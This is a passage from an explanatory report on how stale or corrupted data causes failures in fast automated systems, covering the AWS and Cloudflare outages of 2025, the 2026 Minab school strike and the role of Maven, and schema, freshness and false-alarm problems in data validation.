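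That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays. After passing its check, it worked slowly through the addresses while the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere and started a clean-up routine to delete plans that were many generations old. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date, so nothing blocked the change. The clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which was now in force, leaving the address with no machines behind it. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

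| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's regional address stops working, and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes restore some internal services and tools needed for the repair |
| 2:25 am | The address records are complete again, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting an overloaded system that manages physical servers |
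| 5:28 am | That system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic process that has been removing healthy capacity |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends |

The engineers took two hours and 37 minutes to correct the bad record, but its effects lasted almost twelve hours more. Tight coupling explains much of the extra time. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to regularly renew a "lease" on each server, so leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue.

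Later in the morning, another automatic check used out-of-date information. It tested newly started servers before their network settings had arrived, so it marked some healthy equipment as failed. It took that equipment out of service, then restored it when the next test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checking system and made it remove even more capacity.

Speed contributed to the original fault, although the Enactor that did the damage was the slow one. Checking a plan only once, at the start, is safe enough if applying it takes a moment and little else changes meanwhile, but it becomes unsafe when the rest of the system produces newer plans faster than one Enactor can apply an old one. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on.

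### The Cloudflare outage and staged rollout

Four weeks later, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage that did involve a machine-learning system. The fault was in a file that the model needed and in software that couldn't handle the file, and again the model itself made no error.

Cloudflare (2025) explains that its model scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, or automated program. The model relies on a file that lists its features, or input values. Cloudflare rebuilt this file with a database query every five minutes and sent it across its whole network so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of bots.

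At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on the database. The query had been written on the assumption that it could read only one set of tables. The change gave it access to a second set describing the same data, so it listed many features twice. The file normally held about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that read it, and the software crashed.

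Cloudflare's timeline lists the first customer errors at 11:28, although its main text gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, an engineer began investigating a minute later, and the company opened an incident call at 11:35. Despite this quick detection, the company took about two hours to find the cause.

The fast refresh made the diagnosis harder. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so some parts of the database produced a bad file and others a good one. Every five minutes the network might fail or recover, depending on which part had run the query. The team suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by routing two important services around the fault. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped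 producing it at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

Detection time, including the time taken to stop the process, was nearly three hours, enough for about 35 rebuilds at one every five minutes. If the company had rebuilt the file once a day, a single bad version could still have caused the crash, but engineers would have faced a steady failure instead of an intermittent one.

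The same file also caused a failure that was harder to notice. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version returned visible error pages, while the old version kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors without seeing an error message. The import program that enters 0 for an unknown number of people makes a similar error.

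A month after the outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out what the company would change. By then a second change had broken its network, on 5 December, affecting 28 per cent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both times, a faulty setting had reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software through a *staged rollout*, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. The system automatically withdrew the software if something looked wrong. Cloudflare had never applied this method to settings and data files. It concluded that near-instant changes were often useful but "rarely necessary".

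In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. A new internal tool, Snapstone, releases settings and data files gradually, monitors the effect and reverses the change if a problem appears. Software that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, traffic passes without a bot score. The company expects that a repeat of the November file would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This forecast fits the timeline, since the first automated test reacted within minutes.

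Staged rollout reduces the damage when one faulty record feeds many decisions. If the first stage covers 1 per cent of the traffic and an alarm stops the rollout there, the fault affects a hundredth as many requests in the same time. Each stage also gives engineers time to stop the next one. Organisations can still release updates frequently. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare began more than 50 releases of a single system, often with several in progress at once.

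The method works only if a fault shows up soon enough in something the organisation measures, as a crash does. A bot score of zero for every request would show up only if somebody tracked the scores, for example with a drift alarm. The clinic's false entry would pass every stage, because cutting off one building by mistake produces no unusual reading at the electricity company. "Fail stale" also suits some data better than others. An hour-old bot-detection file is nearly as good as a new one, but relying on an hour-old reading of the load on a power line may be dangerous.

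### When faster checking makes up for lost slack

Automation also speeds up checking, and it may perform better than people when time is short. In *The PERFORM Study*, which tested doctors in training and language models on obstetrics and gynaecology cases, a time limit cut the doctors' accuracy from 73.2 to 49.6 per cent and the models' from 76.9 to 67.5 per cent. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, AI advice reduced the pathologists' average error under the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points, even though some of the advice was wrong.

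The worked example shows how good an automatic check has to be. Suppose the fast company adds a program that tests every input before the six-minute wait begins. To keep the risk per decision as low as in the slow process, the program must catch about 86 per cent of the bad inputs, roughly the share that the day's wait used to catch. To keep the daily number of uncaught errors from rising with a hundred times as many decisions, it must catch about 99.9 per cent. A company that used to leave 990 useful decisions unmade each day might reasonably accept the first target, but that target is harder to justify if the company makes the extra decisions merely because they have become easy to make.

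A program can reach either figure only if it reads an independent source, such as the billing records, rather than fetching the same register entry again. Where no such source exists in digital form, a person who telephones the building has an advantage over even the fastest program.

The worked example left out the chance that facts change during the wait. If facts of some kind last five days on average, 1 − e^(−1/5), or 18 per cent, of the records that were right at the start of a 24-hour wait are wrong by the end. The wait catches errors in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, so it does far more harm than good unless the company checks the facts again at the end. With the assumptions above, the two effects balance for facts that last about eight weeks on average. For shorter-lived facts, such as the load on a power line, acting quickly on a fresh reading is safer than holding the decision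 for a day. The use of a building, which has a 2 per cent chance of changing in a year, has only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of changing during the wait, so the extra day adds very little risk that the record will be out of date.

Automatic checks take time. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how long a language model took to accept or reject proposals against a deadline of 2.1 seconds. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, 96.7 per cent of its answers arrived in time. The answers with the most reasoning produced roughly ten times the average gain, but none met the deadline. A system built to act within two seconds may therefore exclude the checks that would help it most.

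A company can check its data quickly and still wait before acting. The electricity company can let a program search every database within a minute and still hold the disconnection until an engineer has telephoned the building. It loses that option only when delay is dangerous, such as when demand exceeds supply and the grid will fail unless somebody cuts the load at once. The company can prepare for such emergencies by verifying the buildings most likely to appear on the list months earlier, before a wrong entry has cut off anyone's power.

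## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Armed forces, like the electricity company, can check their lists of buildings long before acting on them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still labelled the school as a military site, although a fence had separated it from the naval base next door for about ten years.

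*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and their accounts conflict in places.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post's analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and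 early 2016. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the fenced-off school within the same walled compound as the base, which may help explain how an analyst could take them for one site.

Anyone could have learned about the school online. It had its own website, and archived copies describe the school as next to a Guards compound, according to *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026).

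The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US database of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs military operations in the Middle East, uses the entries to plan strikes. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official says that specialists designate a building years in advance, and that it may not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. This saves work in peacetime, but when a government plans a large campaign, hundreds of neglected reviews must be done at once.

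An analyst flagged the changes at Minab in 2019, according to a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times and is summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The invented electricity company had the same problem, since its billing department knew about the clinic but that information never reached the disconnection program.

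According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. An image from about 2019 would already have shown the school's separate entrances and play area, so if the report is right, the outdated data that mattered was the label analysts had given the building earlier. A rule that rejected old images would have prompted someone to get a new one, but a new image helps only if a person or program checks what the building is now.

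The entry may also have contained an error from the start. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area. If the building was never a factory, that description was a corrupted input rather than an outdated one. The New York Times's sources mention only an outdated military label.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

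In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings from the military's own software that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes that included the one on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

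The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, and that they repeatedly called for the old intelligence to be re-verified. Common Dreams, also relaying CNN, reports that messages went to senior officials. The platform evidently did not prevent them from proceeding.

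The alerts seem to have been about the age of the intelligence, and none of these accounts describes a warning that the building was a school. An old record is often still correct. If sites changed their use at the 2 per cent a year assumed earlier for city buildings, a ten-year-old entry would have about an 18 per cent chance of being false. That risk is far too high for a missile strike, but a commander who ignored such warnings would usually be relying on a correct record, and might come to treat the warnings as a formality.

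No official has disclosed how many targets carried a warning. If only twenty did, staff could have checked them all in an afternoon. But if most did, the warnings couldn't have helped staff choose which targets to check first, and commanders would have had to delay many strikes or accept the risk.

Two further reviews could have exposed the error. The Decoder describes an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started target vetting. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed anything odd, they would ask for a computer-vision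 program to compare old and new satellite images. A reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to request that comparison.

### Maven and the first 24 hours

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines surveillance, sensor readings, logistics and intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it existed. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also helped choose the weapons. The system works with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

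Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that advanced AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) recounts it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. With Maven, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of the hours it once took. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it didn't.

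If this account is accurate, those staff were relying on a check that did not exist. That can be more dangerous than knowing there is no check, because people who believe a program has tested the data have less reason to test it themselves. A clear statement of what Maven did not verify would have been an easy way to correct this belief.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. Erfan treats the addition as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike, but a company can improve a product after an accident it didn't cause. A customer that never asked for such a feature also shares responsibility for its absence, and Larry Lewis,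 a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them. Still, the addition suggests that Palantir could have built one earlier. Civilian protection has since become part of the company's marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but Palantir has published no test of how many stale targets the new feature catches.

The Pentagon had meanwhile removed many of the people whose job was to prevent such strikes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more deeply before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Congress had created a Pentagon office for the same purpose, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it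 back dramatically. Erfan cites Bloomberg figures showing a cut of about 90 per cent, which left fewer than 20 people in the whole department. CENTCOM's own team shrank from ten people to one, a figure that also appears in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If checking a target against current images and public maps takes half an hour, the ten people on the team before the cut could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, a little over a working week. One person would need 500 hours, about three months. The old team might also have missed the school, since it may not have examined every target, but it could feasibly have checked the whole first-day list.

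### The death toll and the inquiry

Counts of the dead differ, partly because some cover only children. The most detailed count comes from the Minab prosecutor and appears in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on Crust News, a website hostile to the Trump administration.

| Who gave the figure | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in March (Ali and Stewart) | 150 students |
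| NPR, in March (Michigan Public) | At least 165 |
| Iranian officials, in March (The New York Times) | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July (Cohen) | 182, of whom 168 were children |
| Bloomberg, in September (Erfan) | At least 123 children |
| Minab prosecutor, final count (Crust News) | 156, of whom 120 were pupils |

According to the prosecutor, the victims were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. On this count, 73 of the pupils were boys, although many news reports describe a girls' school. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and could immediately match some of them to details on body bags and caskets.

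According to Cohen, within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible, and evidence of outdated intelligence was already emerging. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers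 had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections.

CNN's sources also said the military had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and that CENTCOM had delayed the findings because the failures went back years and needed further study.

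The delay matters for more than accountability, because commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used information from the interviews with the people involved to avoid similar mistakes. CENTCOM restricted those interviews to a handful of officers. The US had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and 13,000 by the end of the first month. If the school's entry was out of date, others in the same database probably were too. The Post reported that the military was assigning extra analysts to vet targets, but nobody has said how many other false entries they found.

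In September a UN fact-finding mission went further than the leaked Pentagon findings, concluding that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the US had committed a war crime and that leaving the target database out of date was worse than simple negligence. The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible. Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

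### Where a check existed, was missing or was overridden

The reports describe seven opportunities to discover that the building was a school.

| When | Possible check | What reportedly happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | Routine review of the entry | Staff reviewed the building several times but kept the label | Existed but failed |
| 2019 | An analyst's note | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database | Link missing |
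| Before the strike | Review by civilian-harm staff | CENTCOM's team had shrunk to one, and none of these officials reviewed the site | Mostly removed |
| Before the strike | Warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them | Overridden |
| Before the strike | Optional target vetting | Nobody has said whether it took place | Unknown |
| Before the strike | An automatic test in Maven | Some staff expected one, but Maven raised no flag | Apparently missing |
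| Last 24 to 48 hours | Final human review | Usual practice, but no details are public | Unknown |

In Bajaj's terms, the military's blindness was incidental, because the information that would have exposed the error was already in its computers. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have been enough if somebody had acted on the note.

If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings are the most damaging detail. A lost note can explain why commanders didn't know about the school, but they had been warned that nobody had recently confirmed the intelligence they were relying on. They also had more control over the deadline than a grid operator facing a sudden shortage. The US and Israel chose when to start the war, and a building doesn't move, so CENTCOM could have checked it first or struck it later. Surprise may have been a reason to hit some targets within hours, but no official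 has publicly explained why this building had to be among them.

### Three explanations for the strike

The sources for Albergotti's article blame the people who compiled the target lists. They say the Minab base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one planners had selected in advance, probably from lists the US had built up over decades. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so AI would have had little to do with targeting a fixed building already on a list. Officials cited by the New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error.

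The dates support this view of how the error began, since the label was already wrong by about 2016, before the Pentagon's early work on Maven in 2017. Albergotti also suggested that analysts might have known about the school but failed to add it to the database, which fits the 2019 note. But explaining how the label became wrong doesn't settle why nobody corrected it before the strike. The article appeared in March, months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and Bloomberg reported how staff had relied on Maven.

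An analysis in Lawfare blames the Defense Department for using a deeply flawed process to select targets, and argues that whether AI was part of that process is the wrong issue. It says the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven programme, says in The Decoder's article that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, Shanahan could barely find people to do the work. Shanahan also sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

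Much of the record fits this account, including the unconnected databases and the late replacement for MIDB. The cuts to civilian-harm staff fit less well, because they came in 2025 and can't explain why nobody acted on the 2019 note or why earlier reviewers left the label unchanged. They can only help explain why nobody caught the error in 2026. Institutional neglect is also such a broad cause that almost any accident would seem to confirm it. To separate its effect from that of AI, investigators would have to ask whether the same neglected institution would have hit the school if it had still been working at its old pace.

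Woodcock and Dorsey see the strike as a structural result of processing old intelligence faster. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. Lewis, who has investigated civilian harm, said that it often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

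The figure of 1,000 targets in a day is weaker evidence that speed contributed to the error than it seems, because people had prepared many of those strikes over weeks or years. The pace of the strikes matters only if people also spent less time checking the targets. Bloomberg's report that Maven cut list-building and vetting from hours to minutes bears directly on this, as does the word "expediency". Three people familiar with US procedures also told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets might not have received fresh vetting. However, the entry had also stayed wrong for seven years after the analyst's note, when nobody was in a hurry.

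Greater capacity may also raise the share of strikes that go wrong. A force that can hit 100 targets in a day will choose the most important, which analysts have probably studied most closely. If it can hit 1,000, it will also hit less important targets, whose records get less attention. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on missiles and other countries, so the Minab base may have been one of these less studied targets. But Trump had made the navy a priority in this war, so planners might have included the base in a smaller campaign as well.

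The evidence in the reports is stronger for human and institutional failure as the origin of the error than for any claim about AI. CNN's anonymous sources directly described pressure to produce targets quickly. Maven's contribution is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Bloomberg's account of an unpublished review. That account lists flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Some headlines made much stronger claims. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* names Palantir's AI as the origin, although its summary describes overuse of Maven as one factor among several.

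### The Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999

The US military has made a similar mistake without AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the CIA, relying on outdated maps and careless methods, had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

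George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", and that it had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. That explanation would fit much of what journalists have reported about Minab.

At Minab, too, one organisation supplied the target information and another acted on it. CENTCOM's officers were responsible for checking the DIA's data and were supposed to update old data with newer images. A legal analysis in Just Security notes that the officers reportedly created the coordinates without comparing the data with current imagery. When each organisation can assume that the other has checked an entry, it may pass through both without anyone checking a current image of the building.

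The two cases involved different errors. The CIA chose the wrong building for a target that existed elsewhere. At Minab, the US knew which building it was aiming at, and that building had once been part of a military site. A more recent map of embassies could have prevented the first error, but preventing the second required somebody to notice that the use of a familiar building had changed.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that outdated data can lead to a mistaken strike without AI. But two strikes 27 years apart can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more likely. That would require knowing what share of the targets attacked in each campaign were hit because of outdated records. For Iran, neither the number of those mistakes nor the total number of targets attacked is public.

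Time pressure can also cause disaster without AI or an old database. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Automation could in principle help such people by doing routine work, which would leave them more time for doubtful cases. But at Minab the military seems to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

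### What remains undisclosed about the AI's role

Nobody outside the investigation knows how the school got onto the target list for 28 February. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been a target before Maven was involved. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and another Post source could not say whether the school was among them. If the site was an old target, Maven may only have carried it forward and ranked it, but software may have suggested the site if it was new.

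Accounts also differ on who or what produced the coordinates. The New York Times says that officers at CENTCOM created them, while the Post says that Maven issued precise coordinates during the planning. Both could be true if the officers worked in Maven and approved the coordinates it displayed. In that case, the important fact would be how closely they checked them.

Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder writes that the model, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes the narrower job of scanning and summarising documents. None of them reports that Claude processed anything about the school.

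The CNN and Bloomberg reports also seem to conflict about the warnings. CNN's sources describe alerts in the platform used to develop targets, while Bloomberg's say that Maven failed to flag stale intelligence that some staff expected it to catch. Perhaps the alerts belonged to a separate program and never appeared in Maven, in which case engineers would need to connect the two. Or Maven may have displayed general warnings about the age of its data without pointing out the specific contradiction at Minab, in which case engineers would need to add a check against outside sources.

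"Overreliance" could also describe several kinds of behaviour. Staff may have skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, approved its suggestions too quickly, or used it to process more targets than they could review. Training might help with skipped checks, but if staff had too many targets to review, commanders would have to accept a shorter list. A log of what Maven displayed about the building, who opened the entry and how long they spent on it could distinguish between these behaviours, but the Pentagon has not released one.

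## Checking data on arrival: schema and freshness tests

The alerts that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike seem to have come from an automatic test of how old the intelligence was. Companies also test data automatically when it arrives, before a model or a person uses it. *Schema validation* tests whether the data is complete and has the expected fields, types and ranges. A *freshness check* tests whether it is recent enough for the decision that depends on it. Schema validation finds many corrupted inputs, but a stale record usually passes because it was correct and well formed when created.

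### How schema validation works

Suppose the electricity company wants to test each night's copy of the land register. A program reads the past year's copies and records which values occur in each field, how low and high the numbers go, and how often the field is blank. It uses this summary to derive a *schema*, a set of rules that normal data should satisfy. An engineer reviews the rules and removes any that held only by chance.

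In this example, the use of a building must be one of 14 known categories. The number of people on site must be zero or more, and no more than 3 per cent of records may leave it blank. The survey date must be a real date in the past. Warehouses must make up between 8 and 12 per cent of all buildings. The program then tests the new batch:

| Plot | Use | People on site | Last surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
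| 1041 | Shop | 12 | 4 May 2025 | Passes |
| 1042 | Clinic | −3 | 9 June 2025 | Fails: number below zero |
| 1043 | WH | 5 | 2 June 2025 | Fails: unknown category |
| 1044 | School | (blank) | 11 June 2025 | Passes, but adds to the share of blanks |
| 2207 | Warehouse | 0 | 12 March 2019 | Passes |

Some faults show up only when the whole batch is checked together. One blank is acceptable, but if a fifth of the records have blanks, a form or an import program has probably broken. If the share of records listed as warehouses jumps from 10 to 40 per cent overnight, the surveyor's office has probably changed its codes.

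When data breaks a rule, the program can alert an engineer and carry on, or it can block the data. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes the stricter option, in which the program quarantines the whole batch until engineers fix it. Blocking keeps errors out but forces the company to work from yesterday's copy. Like Cloudflare's "fail stale" approach, this suits a land register, which changes slowly, better than the load on a power line, which changes quickly.

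### The Amazon and Google systems

Programmers have long written unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one part of a program works. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, presented a system at Amazon for writing similar tests for data. In their example, a video company tests its viewing logs. Every record needs a customer number, a viewing must start before it ends, and the log can't contain more titles than the company offers. The system gives a warning if a batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four. (The standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies.)

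The system can also suggest rules, and an experiment on data from 5,180 Twitter users showed why a person should review them. The system examined a tenth of the records and suggested that the language field should contain only the ten values found there. Of the remaining records, 99.1 per cent satisfied this rule. Some failures were false alarms about rare but valid languages, such as Turkish and Hungarian. But the failures also led the researchers to a real fault, the use of both "en-gb" and "en-GB" for the same language. The system also wrongly suggested that no two users should have posted the same number of messages.

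Schelter and colleagues report what Amazon's teams learned from using the system, but not how many errors it prevented. Teams did less manual checking of samples for blank fields and missing rows. Dataset producers could also stop publishing a dataset when a test failed, before other teams trained models on it.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that tested several petabytes (several million gigabytes) of data a day for hundreds of product teams. One difficulty was that machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when their data is wrong. A model that receives a nonsensical number usually returns a prediction instead of an error message.

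Another difficulty was *training–serving skew*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The click count described earlier had this fault because one program fetched it much later than another. To find skew, engineers can save the data the live model receives, match each saved record with the training record for the same item, and compare the two field by field. If the training record has 900 clicks and the live one has 40, the two programs are measuring different things. If engineers can't match individual records, they can compare how often each value occurs in the two datasets.

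Heavy use at Google suggests that teams found the tests worth running, but it doesn't show how many harmful errors the tests stopped. Engineers at Meta built tests based on both the Google and the Amazon work, and still had many problems with corrupted data. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call schema validation "necessary but not sufficient" in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*. False alarms were a large part of the trouble.

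### False alarms

A rule that raises one false alarm a year seems harmless. If a quantity follows the normal bell curve, it will stray more than three standard deviations from its average on 0.27 per cent of days, or about once a year, when nothing is wrong. With 100 such rules on unrelated fields, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 24%.

Datasets at Meta had 20,000 fields or more. One such rule per field would produce about 54 false alarms every day.

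For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine-learning systems in use. When discussing data errors, the engineers complained most often about false alarms. One estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Some teams silenced their alerts, which could hide real failures. Another engineer's company had built a model to filter the alerts from its other models. None of the engineers said their company had found settings that caught real problems without many false alarms.

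The 90 per cent is one person's estimate, and the researchers recruited people through professional networks and online groups, so the study can't show how common false alarms are. It does describe how a useful warning loses its effect. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), another interview study, found that on-call engineers investigate only a fraction of data-quality alerts, and that tests become hard to maintain when the people who understood them leave. One engineer described a fault that a good rule can find: "This data is supposed to have 50 states, there's only 40".

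Meta's engineers had similar trouble with alerts that fired whenever the share of filled-in values in a field fell by more than 30 per cent. So many were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. A model with tens of thousands of inputs can often lose an unimportant one without making worse predictions, so even an accurate alert might not be worth investigating.

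Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues therefore counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performed worse the next day. They designed a method called GATE to predict this before the new model went into use. GATE reduces each day's data to six statistics per field, including the average, the share of filled-in values and the number of different values. It then expresses each statistic as a distance from its recent average:

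z = (today's value − average of the past week) / standard deviation of the past week.

Next, GATE groups fields that tend to change together and averages the distances within each group. If a fault in the app's sound breaks fifty related fields, engineers receive one alert about sound instead of fifty. Finally, GATE compares the day with the most similar normal days from the past, so a quiet Saturday can match earlier Saturdays. It raises an alert if the day looks very different even from those.

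The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. They measured *precision*, the share of alerts that were right, with the alert threshold set low enough to catch 90 per cent of the real failures. The comparison is with an earlier automatic method:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a failure, depending on the definition | 17–33% | 44–59% |
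| Precision when catching 90% of failures | 2.9 times as high | 1.3 times as high |
| Average precision across all thresholds | 2.3 times as high | 0.9 times as high |

The study's headline figure of 2.1 is the average of 2.9 and 1.3. It is a ratio, so a team can't use it alone to work out what share of its own alerts would be right. If a quarter of the older method's alerts were right, a 2.9-fold improvement would mean that nearly three-quarters of the newer method's alerts were right. Under the strictest definition of a failure, the first dataset contained only about five bad days, so one or two alerts could change the result noticeably.

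GATE's averaging suits a video recommendation system, where one broken input among thousands rarely matters, but it would work poorly for a disconnection list because a single field, the building's use, can decide whether a clinic loses power.

Blocking a retrained model over a false alarm also does harm, because the older model stays in use. Meta could have kept out every corrupted dataset by never deploying a retrained model, but its models would soon have been out of date. Elsewhere, most engineering teams seem to ignore alerts, according to research cited in the conference version of the Meta study, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023).

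### Tests written by AI

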